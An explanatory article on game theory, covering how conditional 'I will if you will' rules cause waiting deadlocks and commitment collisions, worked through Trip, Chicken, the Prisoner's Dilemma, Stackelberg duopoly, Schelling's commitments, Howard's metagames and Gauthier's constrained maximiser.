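# Stalemates between agents that react to each other: move order, observation and commitment

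## How two agents that wait for each other get stuck

Two agents can reach a stalemate when each makes its move depend on the other's. The agents may be people, firms, states, robots or computer programs, and the stalemate can keep them from an outcome both prefer. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose. Mathematicians and economists began to study the effects of move order in the 1920s. Philosophers and computer scientists later extended the work to agents that predict each other and to programs that read each other's code.

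A small example shows most of the difficulty. Ann and Ben would enjoy a trip together, but each would rather stay at home than travel alone. Ann tells Ben, "I will go if you go," and Ben says the same to Ann. Both mean this literally, so each will set out only after learning that the other has. They can set out on any morning, and every evening each learns what the other did that day.

On the first morning neither Ann nor Ben has learned anything, so both stay at home. That evening each learns that the other stayed. On the second morning neither has a departure to respond to, so both stay again. The same happens every morning after that, and they never leave. Suppose instead that Ann sets out on the fourth morning without waiting for Ben. He hears of it that evening and follows on the fifth morning. Ann has travelled alone for one day, and both now have the trip they wanted. Either of them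 could go first, and it does no harm if both set out unprompted on the same morning.

Ann and Ben are *reactive agents*, meaning that each agent's move depends on what that agent sees or predicts the other doing. They are in a *waiting deadlock*, in which neither moves because each will move only after the other. Neither has broken a promise. *Two Theories of Agreement* (2007) lists this among the objections to the view that an agreement consists of undertakings by the parties. If each undertaking is conditional on the other, both parties comply by doing nothing.

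The two rules allow both people to go as well as both to stay. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) point this out in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, where they discuss two people who plan a vacation on the same terms. (Each outcome is a *fixed point*, a pair of actions that agrees with both rules.) Ann and Ben end up with the worse outcome because they start at home and neither will leave before seeing the other leave.

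People can say "I will if you will" and then go for a walk together. To explain this, the philosopher Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, draws on Margaret Gilbert, who reads the condition as being about the other person's commitment, not their action. On this reading the sentence means something like "I'm willing if you're willing", and the speaker is already willing when saying it. The right reply is "Then I will", which treats the condition as settled, so nobody has to start walking first. Velleman remarks that answering "Well, I will if you will" sounds mildly uncooperative, as if the second speaker had not been listening. To avoid getting stuck in this way, the speakers must believe each other, and having spoken must give each of them a motive to act, such as the wish not to have said something false.

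Making promises conditional on other promises instead of acts can also create a new circle. O'Neill (2018), in *Two-Party Agreements as Circular Sets*, imagines that Alice wants Bob to mow her lawn for $10. Suppose she promises to pay if he mows. Bob can then stay silent, and she is bound while he decides whether to mow. So she instead promises to pay if he mows and if he also promises to mow on condition that she pays. Bob protects himself in the same way. But each promise now carries an extra condition that the other did not allow for, so they have no agreement. O'Neill's solution is, roughly, that each should demand the same promise that he or she is making. To state this precisely, he uses a version of set theory in which a set can contain itself.

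Robots that share a space can deadlock by waiting for each other. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), a paper on simulating interacting agents, describes two agents that both plan to stand still because each expects the other to move first. One fix is for an agent to plan as if the other's goal were to stay where it is, so that the plan has the other agent give way. This resolved the deadlocks it was tested on, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general, because the agents decide independently and may both use it, which causes another deadlock.

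Vehicles in a warehouse can also block each other physically. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes vehicles on a track network, each occupying a section that the next one in the circle needs. Those vehicles cannot move, whereas Ann and Ben could leave on any morning if their rules allowed it. The same paper distinguishes deadlock from *livelock*, where agents keep reacting to each other without settling or making progress. For example, two robots detect a possible collision and each retreats to let the other pass.

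The opposite problem arises when each agent tries to act first. Ann and Ben are now driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to give way and locks the steering wheel before finding out what the other has done. Locking the wheel is a *commitment*, a step that binds an agent to an action or a rule so that it cannot choose otherwise later. A *commitment collision* occurs when both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions and a bad outcome follows. Advising an agent to move unprompted therefore helps in a waiting deadlock but is dangerous on the narrow road, where the problem is that both agents already do so.

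### Three games

The two failures differ in their payoffs. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and an *action* is something a player can do. In each cell of the tables below, Ann's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

Trip is the game Ann and Ben played at the start, reduced to a single choice. Game theorists call games with this structure stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

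| Trip | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Ann waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is the game on the narrow road.

| Chicken | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested robbers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, if only one prisoner confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both keep silent, they get two. Cooperating means keeping silent, and defecting means confessing.

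| Prisoner's Dilemma | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player chooses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's best response is always to defect, because she gets 4 instead of 3 if Ben cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

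In Trip, the best response to going is to go, and the best response to waiting is to wait. This gives the game two *Nash equilibria*, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both go, a player who changes to waiting drops from 2 to 0. If both wait, a player who changes to going drops from 0 to −1, so the stalemate is stable even though both players know they would do better if both went.

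Players can miss the better equilibrium in Trip because waiting is safe and going is not. If Ann puts the chance that Ben goes at *p*, going is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 to her, and waiting is worth 0. She should go only if she thinks the chance is better than one in three, so two people who would both love the trip can stay at home because neither is that confident in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says one might expect sensible players to settle on the better equilibrium in an easier game, where they get 10 each if both pick one option, 1 each if both pick the other, and nothing if they fail to match.

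Chicken has two equilibria. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could go straight and get 4 instead of 3. The crash is not an equilibrium either, since either driver could swerve and get 1 instead of 0.

There is a third equilibrium in which the drivers use *mixed strategies*, that is, choose between their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that Ben goes straight. Then Ann expects

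- 4(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 4 − 4*q* from going straight, and
- 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3 − 2*q* from swerving.

The two are equal when *q* is one half. Ann would always go straight if *q* were lower and always swerve if it were higher, so she is willing to randomise only at one half. The same is true of Ben, so each driver goes straight half the time. Since they choose independently, a quarter of their meetings end in a crash. Each gets 2 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both always swerved.

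These odds depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the crash payoffs in the bottom right cell were −5, −5, the balance would come at one seventh and only one meeting in 49 would end in a crash. The average payoff would rise to about 2.7, because the worse accident would make both drivers more careful.

### Order as information

So far, each player has chosen without knowing what the other chose. Game theorists call such moves *simultaneous*, even if they are made at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two competing businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but the moves are simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. Similarly, O'Neill pictures the promises in his model as cards that the parties lay face down and then turn over together. The order in which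 they lay down the cards doesn't matter. Moves are *sequential* when the player who moves later knows the earlier move.

Any simultaneous game can therefore be written as a sequential one in which the later player does not learn of the earlier move. *Game Theory Through Examples* (2014) explains that the moves can then be put in any order. Conversely, a simultaneous game becomes sequential if one player sees the other's move before choosing. For example, if Ben sees Ann's wheel lock a moment before he has to choose, he moves second. Decision theorists have argued since 1969 over whether a good prediction of the other player's move can take the place of seeing it.

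A player's possible plans also depend on what the player can observe. A *strategy* is a complete plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to choose. If Ben learns nothing before he acts, his strategy in Trip is to go, to wait, or to choose randomly between the two. If he first sees what Ann does, he has four unmixed strategies: always go, always wait, do the same as Ann, or do the opposite.

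"I will go if you go" is the third of these plans, and it is an excellent one for someone who moves second, because it makes it safe for Ann to go first. The two people at the start got stuck because they both adopted it. On any given morning, neither knew what the other was about to do, so they were moving simultaneously while each waited for the other to begin a sequential game.

### Playing the games in turn

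*Backward induction* is a method for predicting what happens when Ann moves first and Ben sees her move. It starts with the last move, finding Ben's best response to each thing Ann might do. It then finds Ann's best move given those responses. The method assumes that Ann knows Ben's payoffs and expects him to act on them when his turn comes.

In Trip, if Ann goes, Ben gets 2 for going and 0 for waiting, so he goes. If she waits, he gets −1 for going and 0 for waiting, so he waits. Ann is therefore choosing between 2 and 0, so she goes and Ben follows. Having one agent move before the other prevents the stalemate, whichever of them moves first.

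Both agents waiting can also be a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. Suppose Ben plans to wait whatever Ann does, and Ann, expecting this, waits too. Neither gains by changing only their own plan. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because if Ann did go, Ben would get 2 by following her and 0 by waiting. Ann can therefore disregard Ben's plan unless something binds him to it.

Having Ann move first and Ben respond does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann cooperates, Ben gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so he defects and leaves her with 0. If she defects, he defects too, and she gets 1. Ann therefore defects, and both players get 1, as before. Ben would defect even after seeing Ann cooperate, when he has nothing left to fear, so suspicion is not the obstacle to cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that talking beforehand does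 not help either, because the prisoners cannot enforce an agreement.

In Chicken, the order of moves decides who wins. If Ann moves first and goes straight, Ben gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so he swerves and she gets 4. If she swerves, he goes straight and she gets only 1, so she goes straight. The payoffs are reversed if Ben moves first, so each of them wants to move first. They avoid the crash only because the second driver can see what the first has done.

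This gives a driver in the simultaneous game a reason to change it. According to Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, the way to win is to make the game sequential by committing to go straight, which works only if the opponent knows of the commitment and cares about staying alive. Both drivers can reason like this. If Ann and Ben each lock the wheel before learning that the other has done so, their moves are still simultaneous, neither can swerve, and both get 0.

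## Moving first, moving second and binding oneself, 1928 to 1960

Each driver in Chicken would like to move first. In other games, a player who moves first gives the rival something to exploit. One example is Matching Pennies, in which Ann and Ben each lay down a coin. Ann wins a euro from Ben if the coins show the same face, and Ben wins a euro from Ann if they don't. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

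| Matching Pennies | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If Ann has to show her coin first, Ben shows the opposite face and she loses a euro. If Ben has to show his first, she copies it and wins one. Matching Pennies therefore has a *second-mover advantage*, meaning that a player does better by moving second, after seeing the other's move, than by moving first. Chicken instead has a *first-mover advantage*.

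### Von Neumann's two auxiliary games

The mathematician John von Neumann published a general theory of games in 1928. As Kjeldsen (2001) explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann replaced each player's moves with a single choice of a complete plan for the game, made without knowing anyone else's plan. In a two-player zero-sum game, Ann then tries to maximize her gain and Ben tries to minimize it.

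To find out how far each can push it, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern compared the game with two auxiliary games in their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In the *minorant game*, Ann chooses first and Ben sees her choice before making his own. In the *majorant game*, Ben chooses first and Ann sees his choice. Write *g*(*x*, *y*) for Ann's gain when she chooses *x* and Ben chooses *y*. With best play she gets

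- max over *x* of min over *y* of *g*(*x*, *y*) in the minorant game, and
- min over *y* of max over *x* of *g*(*x*, *y*) in the majorant game.

The second number is never smaller than the first, because Ann cannot do worse when she knows more and Ben knows less. What Ann can expect in the real game, where neither sees the other's choice, lies somewhere between the two. In Matching Pennies the numbers are −1 and 1, so they narrow this down very little.

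The gap closes if the players may randomise. Suppose Ann shows heads with probability *p*. Her average gain is 2*p* − 1 if Ben shows heads and 1 − 2*p* if he shows tails. One of these is negative unless *p* is one half, when both are 0. Ann can guarantee herself an average of 0 by tossing her coin, whatever Ben does, and Ben can hold her to 0 by tossing his.

Von Neumann proved in his *minimax theorem* that the gap closes like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans. Ann can guarantee herself a certain average gain, and Ben can keep her from getting more. Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that this is true even if each player knows the other's strategy. Ann's guarantee still holds if Ben knows the odds she uses, but if he could also see how her coin had landed, he would win every time.

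### A leader and a follower

Two competing firms are not in a zero-sum game, because both lose if they flood the market. In 1838 the French mathematician Cournot studied two firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to produce. In a 1934 book, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg asked what happens in Cournot's problem if one firm takes the other's reactions into account.

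Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If firm A produces *a* and firm B produces *b*, A's profit is *a*(12 − *a* − *b*). A's *reaction function* gives its most profitable output for each output of B, which here is half of 12 − *b*. B's has the same form. If the firms choose simultaneously, each must produce its best response to the other's output, which happens only when both produce 4.

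Now suppose A chooses first and B sees A's choice. A knows that B will respond with 6 − *a*/2, so the price will also be 6 − *a*/2. A's profit is then *a*(6 − *a*/2), which is highest when *a* is 6. B responds with 3.

| Who leads | Outputs of A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both firms | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

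If both firms try to lead, each produces 6, expecting the other to produce 3. Together they produce 12, and the price falls to zero. This is a commitment collision if neither can cut back.

Two firms that both try to follow do not get stuck as Ann and Ben did over their trip. Suppose each expects the other to lead and so produces 3. Each then sees that the other produced less than expected, which makes its own best output 4.5. If both switch to 4.5, the best output becomes 3.75, and further adjustments take it to 4.125 and so on towards 4. The firms' reaction functions have only one fixed point, the simultaneous outcome, whereas Ann's and Ben's rules also had one at which neither moved.

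One condition for leading to work is that A cannot change its output later. Once B has settled on 3, A would earn 20.25 instead of 18 by cutting its own output to 4.5. If B expected this cut, it would produce more than 3. A therefore needs something that ties it to the higher output. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, mention building up stock or a production plant.

B must also see what A has done, and A must know that B will see it. If A produces 6 while B, unable to see this, produces the usual 4, the price is 2 and A earns only 12. Later economists studied followers who see the leader's move imperfectly, and firms that choose when to move. Finally, B must not be able to bind itself first. If B has already committed to 6, A's best response is 3, and B becomes the leader.

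According to Wako and Ohta, Stackelberg thought the follower, which earns less, would eventually try again to lead, so the firms would end up in the leader–leader contest he called a Bowley duopoly. The chapter *Stackelberg* in *Disequilibrium Economics* describes this contest as economic warfare, which the firm with the better financial backing would presumably win.

Wako and Ohta show that the contest can last if someone else pays for it. In their model, a producer sells through two shops and gains when they undercut each other, because the shops then sell more. The producer therefore promises each shop a rebate that makes up for the profit it could have earned as sole leader. Wako and Ohta cite the Japanese frozen-food and beer trades, where the brewer Asahi has paid its retailers rebates of 7 to 9 percent of sales.

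With the games of the previous section, this gives the following payoffs when one player moves first and the other sees the move.

| Game | Payoff to the first mover | Payoff to the second mover |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | −1 | 1 |
| Trip | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 1 |
| Duopoly | 18 | 9 |

### Power through giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a player could gain the advantage of the first move when the rules do not grant it. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

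Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers two parties who would each accept any deal within some range rather than no deal. Whichever deal they reach, at least one of them would have given up a little more, and the other knows it, so reasoning about each other's expectations never settles the matter. A party can settle it by giving up its freedom to concede. Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

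His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says "I won't go higher", because he would still gain by paying somewhat more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

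Schelling points out a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. This kind of commitment moves the negotiation to the third party, and it works best if that person is hard to reach. The buyer could also make the same bet with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much.

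Handing the decision to someone else can also serve as a commitment. A buyer's agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if that is all the board has authorised and the board cannot meet again for months. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks may leave themselves unable to accept less. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more convincing than a private driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling gives a numerical example in which a player who moves second gets 1. If the player irreversibly hands the move to an agent with different incentives, the player gets 3 after paying the agent.

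All these devices work only if the other side learns of the commitment, and sees evidence that it is real, in time to act on it. A party that cannot receive messages may therefore be in a strong position, provided the other side knows this. Schelling notes that such ignorance never helps in a zero-sum game, where the danger is that the opponent will discover one's plans. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who has bound herself wants the other driver to know it.

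Scholars dispute how well this describes real conflicts. Fontaine connects Schelling's work on bargaining to the question of how to demonstrate America's commitment to the "free world", which dominated the country's policy in the mid-1950s. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that the language of microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War led Schelling to misrepresent what happened over Cuba and Vietnam. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he wrote that most of the available methods are ambiguous or unsure.

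### Threats and promises

The buyer's commitment is unconditional, since he will not pay more no matter what the seller does. A threat, as Schelling uses the word, is conditional, and the person making it says he will respond to some act in a way he would prefer not to when the time came. Schelling describes an ordinary commitment as a way to gain the first move, and a threat as a commitment to a strategy for moving second.

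The duopoly shows how much a second mover could gain from this. Suppose that before A chooses its output, firm B binds itself to choose its most profitable output if A produces 2 or less, and to produce enough to drive the price to zero if A produces more. A can now earn at most 10, by producing 2. B responds with 5, the price is 5, and B earns 25, which is more than the 18 it would get as leader. But if A has already produced 6 when it learns of the policy, B must either back down and earn 9 or carry out the threat and earn nothing.

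Unless something binds B to its threat, A can ignore it, for the same reason that Ann could ignore Ben's plan to wait whatever she did. If the threat works, B loses nothing, because it never has to flood the market. Schelling concludes that no threat is too large to deter, as long as the other side believes it. He also rejects the view that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the threatened party more than the one who made it. In his example, someone threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. You will give him the toast if you know he has arranged to have no choice.

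A promise binds its maker to something the other party wants. If Ann moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Ben can bind himself to cooperate whenever she does, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Ben gets 3 instead of 1, although he has given up the chance to get 4 by defecting after she cooperates. In Trip, Ben can say "I will go if you go" as second mover without binding himself, because he would want to follow Ann anyway. Schelling notes that if the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

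Such promises can be hard to make. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling counts a corporation's "right to be sued" as a privilege because without it nobody could safely lend the company money.

Schelling also discusses a case similar to Ann and Ben's waiting deadlock. Two parties are each to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Each is tempted to cheat if the other pays first, and the fear of this stops them from agreeing. He suggests dividing the gift into small instalments, so that each can test the other while risking no more than one instalment. But if both know which instalment is the last and care only about the money, whoever is due to pay second has no reason to pay it. By backward induction, the same is then true of every earlier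 instalment. Schelling's remedy therefore works only if being trusted still has some value after the gift is complete, or if there is some doubt about how the other party reasons.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In a well-known illustration of commitment, a driver in Chicken pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Schelling's own example in the 1956 essay is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. In both cases the other driver has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident.

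If Ann throws out her steering wheel and Ben sees her do it, she has in effect moved first, so he swerves and she gets 4. If Ben does not see it and goes straight half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, she gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. Her average is then 2, the same as if she had kept the wheel.

Schelling's 1960 book gives a description that covers the wheel, the bet and the threat. A player who makes any of these moves visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his or her own payoffs. Ann could get the same result as losing the wheel by committing to pay a fine if she swerves. If Ben goes straight, she gets 0 by going straight and 1 minus the fine by swerving. A fine of more than 1 therefore makes her go straight whatever he does, and Ben, knowing this, swerves. With a smaller fine, she would still swerve if Ben went straight, so the fine would not force him to swerve.

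In principle, a larger table of the kind von Neumann used can include these moves. Schelling built one for a game in which each player had two actions and one player could first commit to either action or to neither. The table grew to 12 rows and 8 columns, and in its solution that player commits and wins, as expected. But Schelling warned that nobody could discover such tactics by studying games already reduced to tables, because the tables omit the timing of moves and the means of communication.

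Ben can throw out his wheel too. Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw out their wheels, and each then sees what the other has done. If only one wheel is gone, the driver who still has a wheel swerves. If both are gone, they crash. If neither is gone, they play the ordinary game and get 2 each on average, assuming they use the mixed equilibrium.

| Before the drive | Ben keeps his wheel | Ben discards it |
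|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps her wheel | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Ann discards hers | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, with less to gain from mutual restraint. Ann does better by discarding her wheel if she thinks the chance that Ben will discard his is below two thirds. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver discards the wheel with probability two thirds. Nearly half of their meetings then end in a crash, compared with a quarter when the wheels cannot be removed. The chance to commit makes both drivers worse off, lowering their average payoff from 2 to 4/3.

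Schelling already saw this danger in his 1956 essay, which imagines a society where everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final. When people bargain face to face, whoever speaks first wins. But if they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author on signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, so that they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. He adds that fear of this outcome may discourage people from committing. He did not work out how often such conflicts would occur, a problem that economists began to model formally in 1982.

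In a footnote to his 1960 book, Schelling discusses striking railway workers in Japan who had stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. He suggests that a driver could respond by setting his engine to a slow forward speed and climbing off in plain view, leaving the strikers to get out of the way. The strikers could defeat this by locking themselves to the track and throwing away the key, but only if the driver learns of it while he is still at the controls.

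Schelling notes that when both sides have committed and the damage has not yet happened, both would gain from undoing the commitments. But they may disagree about how to do it, since each way of backing down leads to a different outcome. Someone whose reputation is at stake also needs a way to back down without losing it. The two sides may therefore remain committed even though both want to back down.

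## Conditional strategies and the circles they create, 1966 to 2025

When Ben binds himself to one of Schelling's threats or promises, he and Ann don't get stuck, because she acts without waiting for him. The game theorist Nigel Howard asked what happens when Ann's choice also depends on Ben's rule. He published his theory in 1966 and developed it in his book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971).

### Howard's metagames

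Howard wanted to show how rational players could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, so he built larger games from the original one. In *'General' Metagames*, he defines a *metagame* as a game in which one player chooses a strategy knowing the strategies of the others.

If Ben is that player, he has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match Ann's action, or do the opposite of it.

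| First metagame | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben matches | Ben reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Ann defects and Ben always defects. If Ben matched Ann's move, she would want to cooperate. But if she is going to cooperate anyway, Ben gets 4 instead of 3 by switching to a rule that defects.

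In the second metagame Ann can respond to such a switch, because her choice depends on Ben's rule. She can cooperate or defect against each of his four rules, which gives her 16 strategies. Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, lists all 64 combinations of her strategies with his rules. Ann's important strategy is to cooperate if Ben's rule is to match her, and to defect otherwise.

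| Ben's rule | Ann's action | Ben's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Match | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Reverse | Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 |

Against this strategy, Ben does best by matching, which gives him 3. Ann would get only 1 by defecting against a player who matches, so she has no reason to change either, and mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. There are two other equilibria. In the first, Ann would also cooperate if Ben always cooperated, although she could exploit him. In the second, each player defects whatever the other does. Taylor reports Howard's proof that further levels add no new equilibrium outcomes.

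Ann's strategy is entirely self-interested. Marinoff points out in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that it gives her the best available payoff against every rule Ben might have. The second metagame therefore works as if Ben announced a rule and Ann then did what was best for her. Ben's announced rule is the binding promise from Schelling's analysis, so Ann must know the rule and Ben must be unable to drop it.

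The game theorist Anatol Rapoport wrote that Howard had resolved the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taylor disagrees because, however much the two prisoners reason about metagames, each must still choose between cooperating and defecting without knowing what the other has chosen. They could make Ben's choice depend on Ann's by giving their strategies to a referee, but that amounts to letting Ben move second. Taylor also complains that Howard sometimes describes real bargaining and sometimes players who only act as if they had predicted each other. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976), Howard calls his solution descriptive, not normative, so it does not tell a prisoner what to do.

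Marinoff thinks the dilemma recurs one level up. If Howard's argument persuades Ann to cooperate, it may also persuade Ben that he can safely exploit her. Marinoff proposes an experiment with 300 pairs of players, some of whom would hear a lecture on metagames before playing, but sees no guarantee that it would make them cooperate more.

Howard avoids circles by putting the two players' rules at different levels. Ben's rule responds to Ann's action, and Ann's strategy responds to Ben's rule, so someone who knows both can work out first what Ann does and then what Ben does. Taylor notes that this fails if both players use rules of the same level. When each player cooperates if and only if the other does, the rules do not determine whether they cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that if one player matches the other's choice and the other does the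 opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules.

Howard's hierarchy excludes such pairs, but it requires one prisoner to match and the other to respond to that rule. Because the two prisoners are in identical positions, they have no basis for deciding who takes which role.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave both players the same rule. He contrasted two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the best expected payoff, and so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and he hoped to derive part of morality from self-interest in this way.

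He considers an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose Ann thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability *p*. She then expects

- 4*p* + (1 − *p*) as a straightforward maximiser, and
- 3*p* + (1 − *p*) as a constrained maximiser.

The first is larger, so apparently she should be a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier replies that *p* differs between the two cases. If others can see what kind of agent Ann is, constrained maximisers will cooperate with her only if she is one too. With them, she then gets 3 as a constrained maximiser and 1 as a straightforward one. Sobel finds further flaws in the argument that Gauthier rejects.

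Gauthier did not need people to be fully transparent. He thought it enough that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. A calculation in his style shows how much better. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *s* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *m* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools and exploits one of them. In all other meetings both people defect. The average payoffs are

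- 1 + 2*rs* − (1 − *r*)*m* for a constrained maximiser, and
- 1 + 3*rm* for a straightforward maximiser.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better when *s* is more than twice *m*. If only a tenth are, *s* must be more than six times *m*, so they need sharper judgement when they are rare.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective. He argues that the model fits one person joining a population that simply follows rules. When two rational players choose their dispositions in response to each other, both become constrained maximisers only under certain conditions.

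These calculations also assume that two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will cooperate. Critics including Holly Smith, in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991), objected that this is circular, because each agent's disposition defines its choice in terms of the other's. Ann will cooperate if she expects Ben to, and Ben will cooperate if he expects Ann to. To predict Ben, Ann needs to know what he expects of her, which depends on the choice she is trying to make. If both cooperate, each has acted on the disposition, but the same is true if both defect and each correctly expected the other to. Seeing each other's dispositions perfectly does not help, because the dispositions fit both outcomes.

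One way to defend Gauthier is to change the condition for cooperating. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* has the agent behave morally towards those "similarly disposed", and *Preference's Progress* has agents cooperate with those "like disposed". If Ann cooperates with anyone who shares her disposition, she no longer has to predict what Ben will do. But her disposition is now to cooperate with people who have that same disposition, so its definition refers to itself. O'Neill used sets that contain themselves to make sense of promises with this structure.

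Critics also objected that if Ann can drop her disposition when the time comes to act on it, she does better by dropping it, and that if she can't, her cooperation is hardly voluntary. Defenders have answered that an intention that was rational to form can also be rational to carry out. This answer helps with the temptation to defect after reaching an agreement, but two constrained maximisers still can't use it to work out which of the two outcomes to expect.

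In 2013 Gauthier replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto optimization. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, so players who both aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome will not settle for it. Their shared aim, rather than the conditional rule, then gets them out of the circle.

Peter Danielson, another philosopher, turned these dispositions into computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his programs can contain lines that allow other programs to read and run them. This makes the circle a practical problem, because if two programs each try to find out what the other will do so that they can do the opposite, they will probably loop forever and never move.

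Danielson wrote an approximation to the constrained maximiser that cooperates with a copy of itself. He also wrote a *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only if the other program would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. This is essentially Ann's strategy in the second metagame. Both programs get 3 against their own copies and 1 against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the constrained maximiser gets 3 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 4.

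These programs show that an agent can cooperate conditionally and still reach a decision when it meets a copy of itself. But they are approximations, and Danielson's constrained maximiser still cannot play against every possible program. The Encyclopedia also notes that it is unclear what counts as success when any two programs might meet, since a program can do well against one set of opponents and badly against another.

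### Rules with no outcome, one outcome or several

Mathematicians can describe all these circles using fixed points. If *R* is Ann's reaction function and *S* is Ben's, the actions *a* and *b* form a fixed point when *a* = *R*(*b*) and *b* = *S*(*a*).

When each player has two actions, each has four reaction functions, the same four rules Ben had in the first metagame, so there are 16 possible pairs. In 12 of these, at least one player ignores the other, and there is exactly one fixed point. If both players match or both reverse, there are two fixed points. If one matches and the other reverses, there are none.

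"Match the other" in Trip has two fixed points, going together and staying at home, and Ann and Ben got stuck at the second because they started there. If instead only Ann sets out on the first day, and each morning after that both copy what the other did the day before, then on the second day Ann stays at home and Ben sets out. They keep swapping every day and never travel together.

They do settle if they respond one at a time. If Ben responds first, he joins Ann and both keep going. If Ann responds first, she comes home and both stay. The same two functions can therefore lead to the best outcome, to the stalemate or to endless swapping, depending on where the players start and who responds when.

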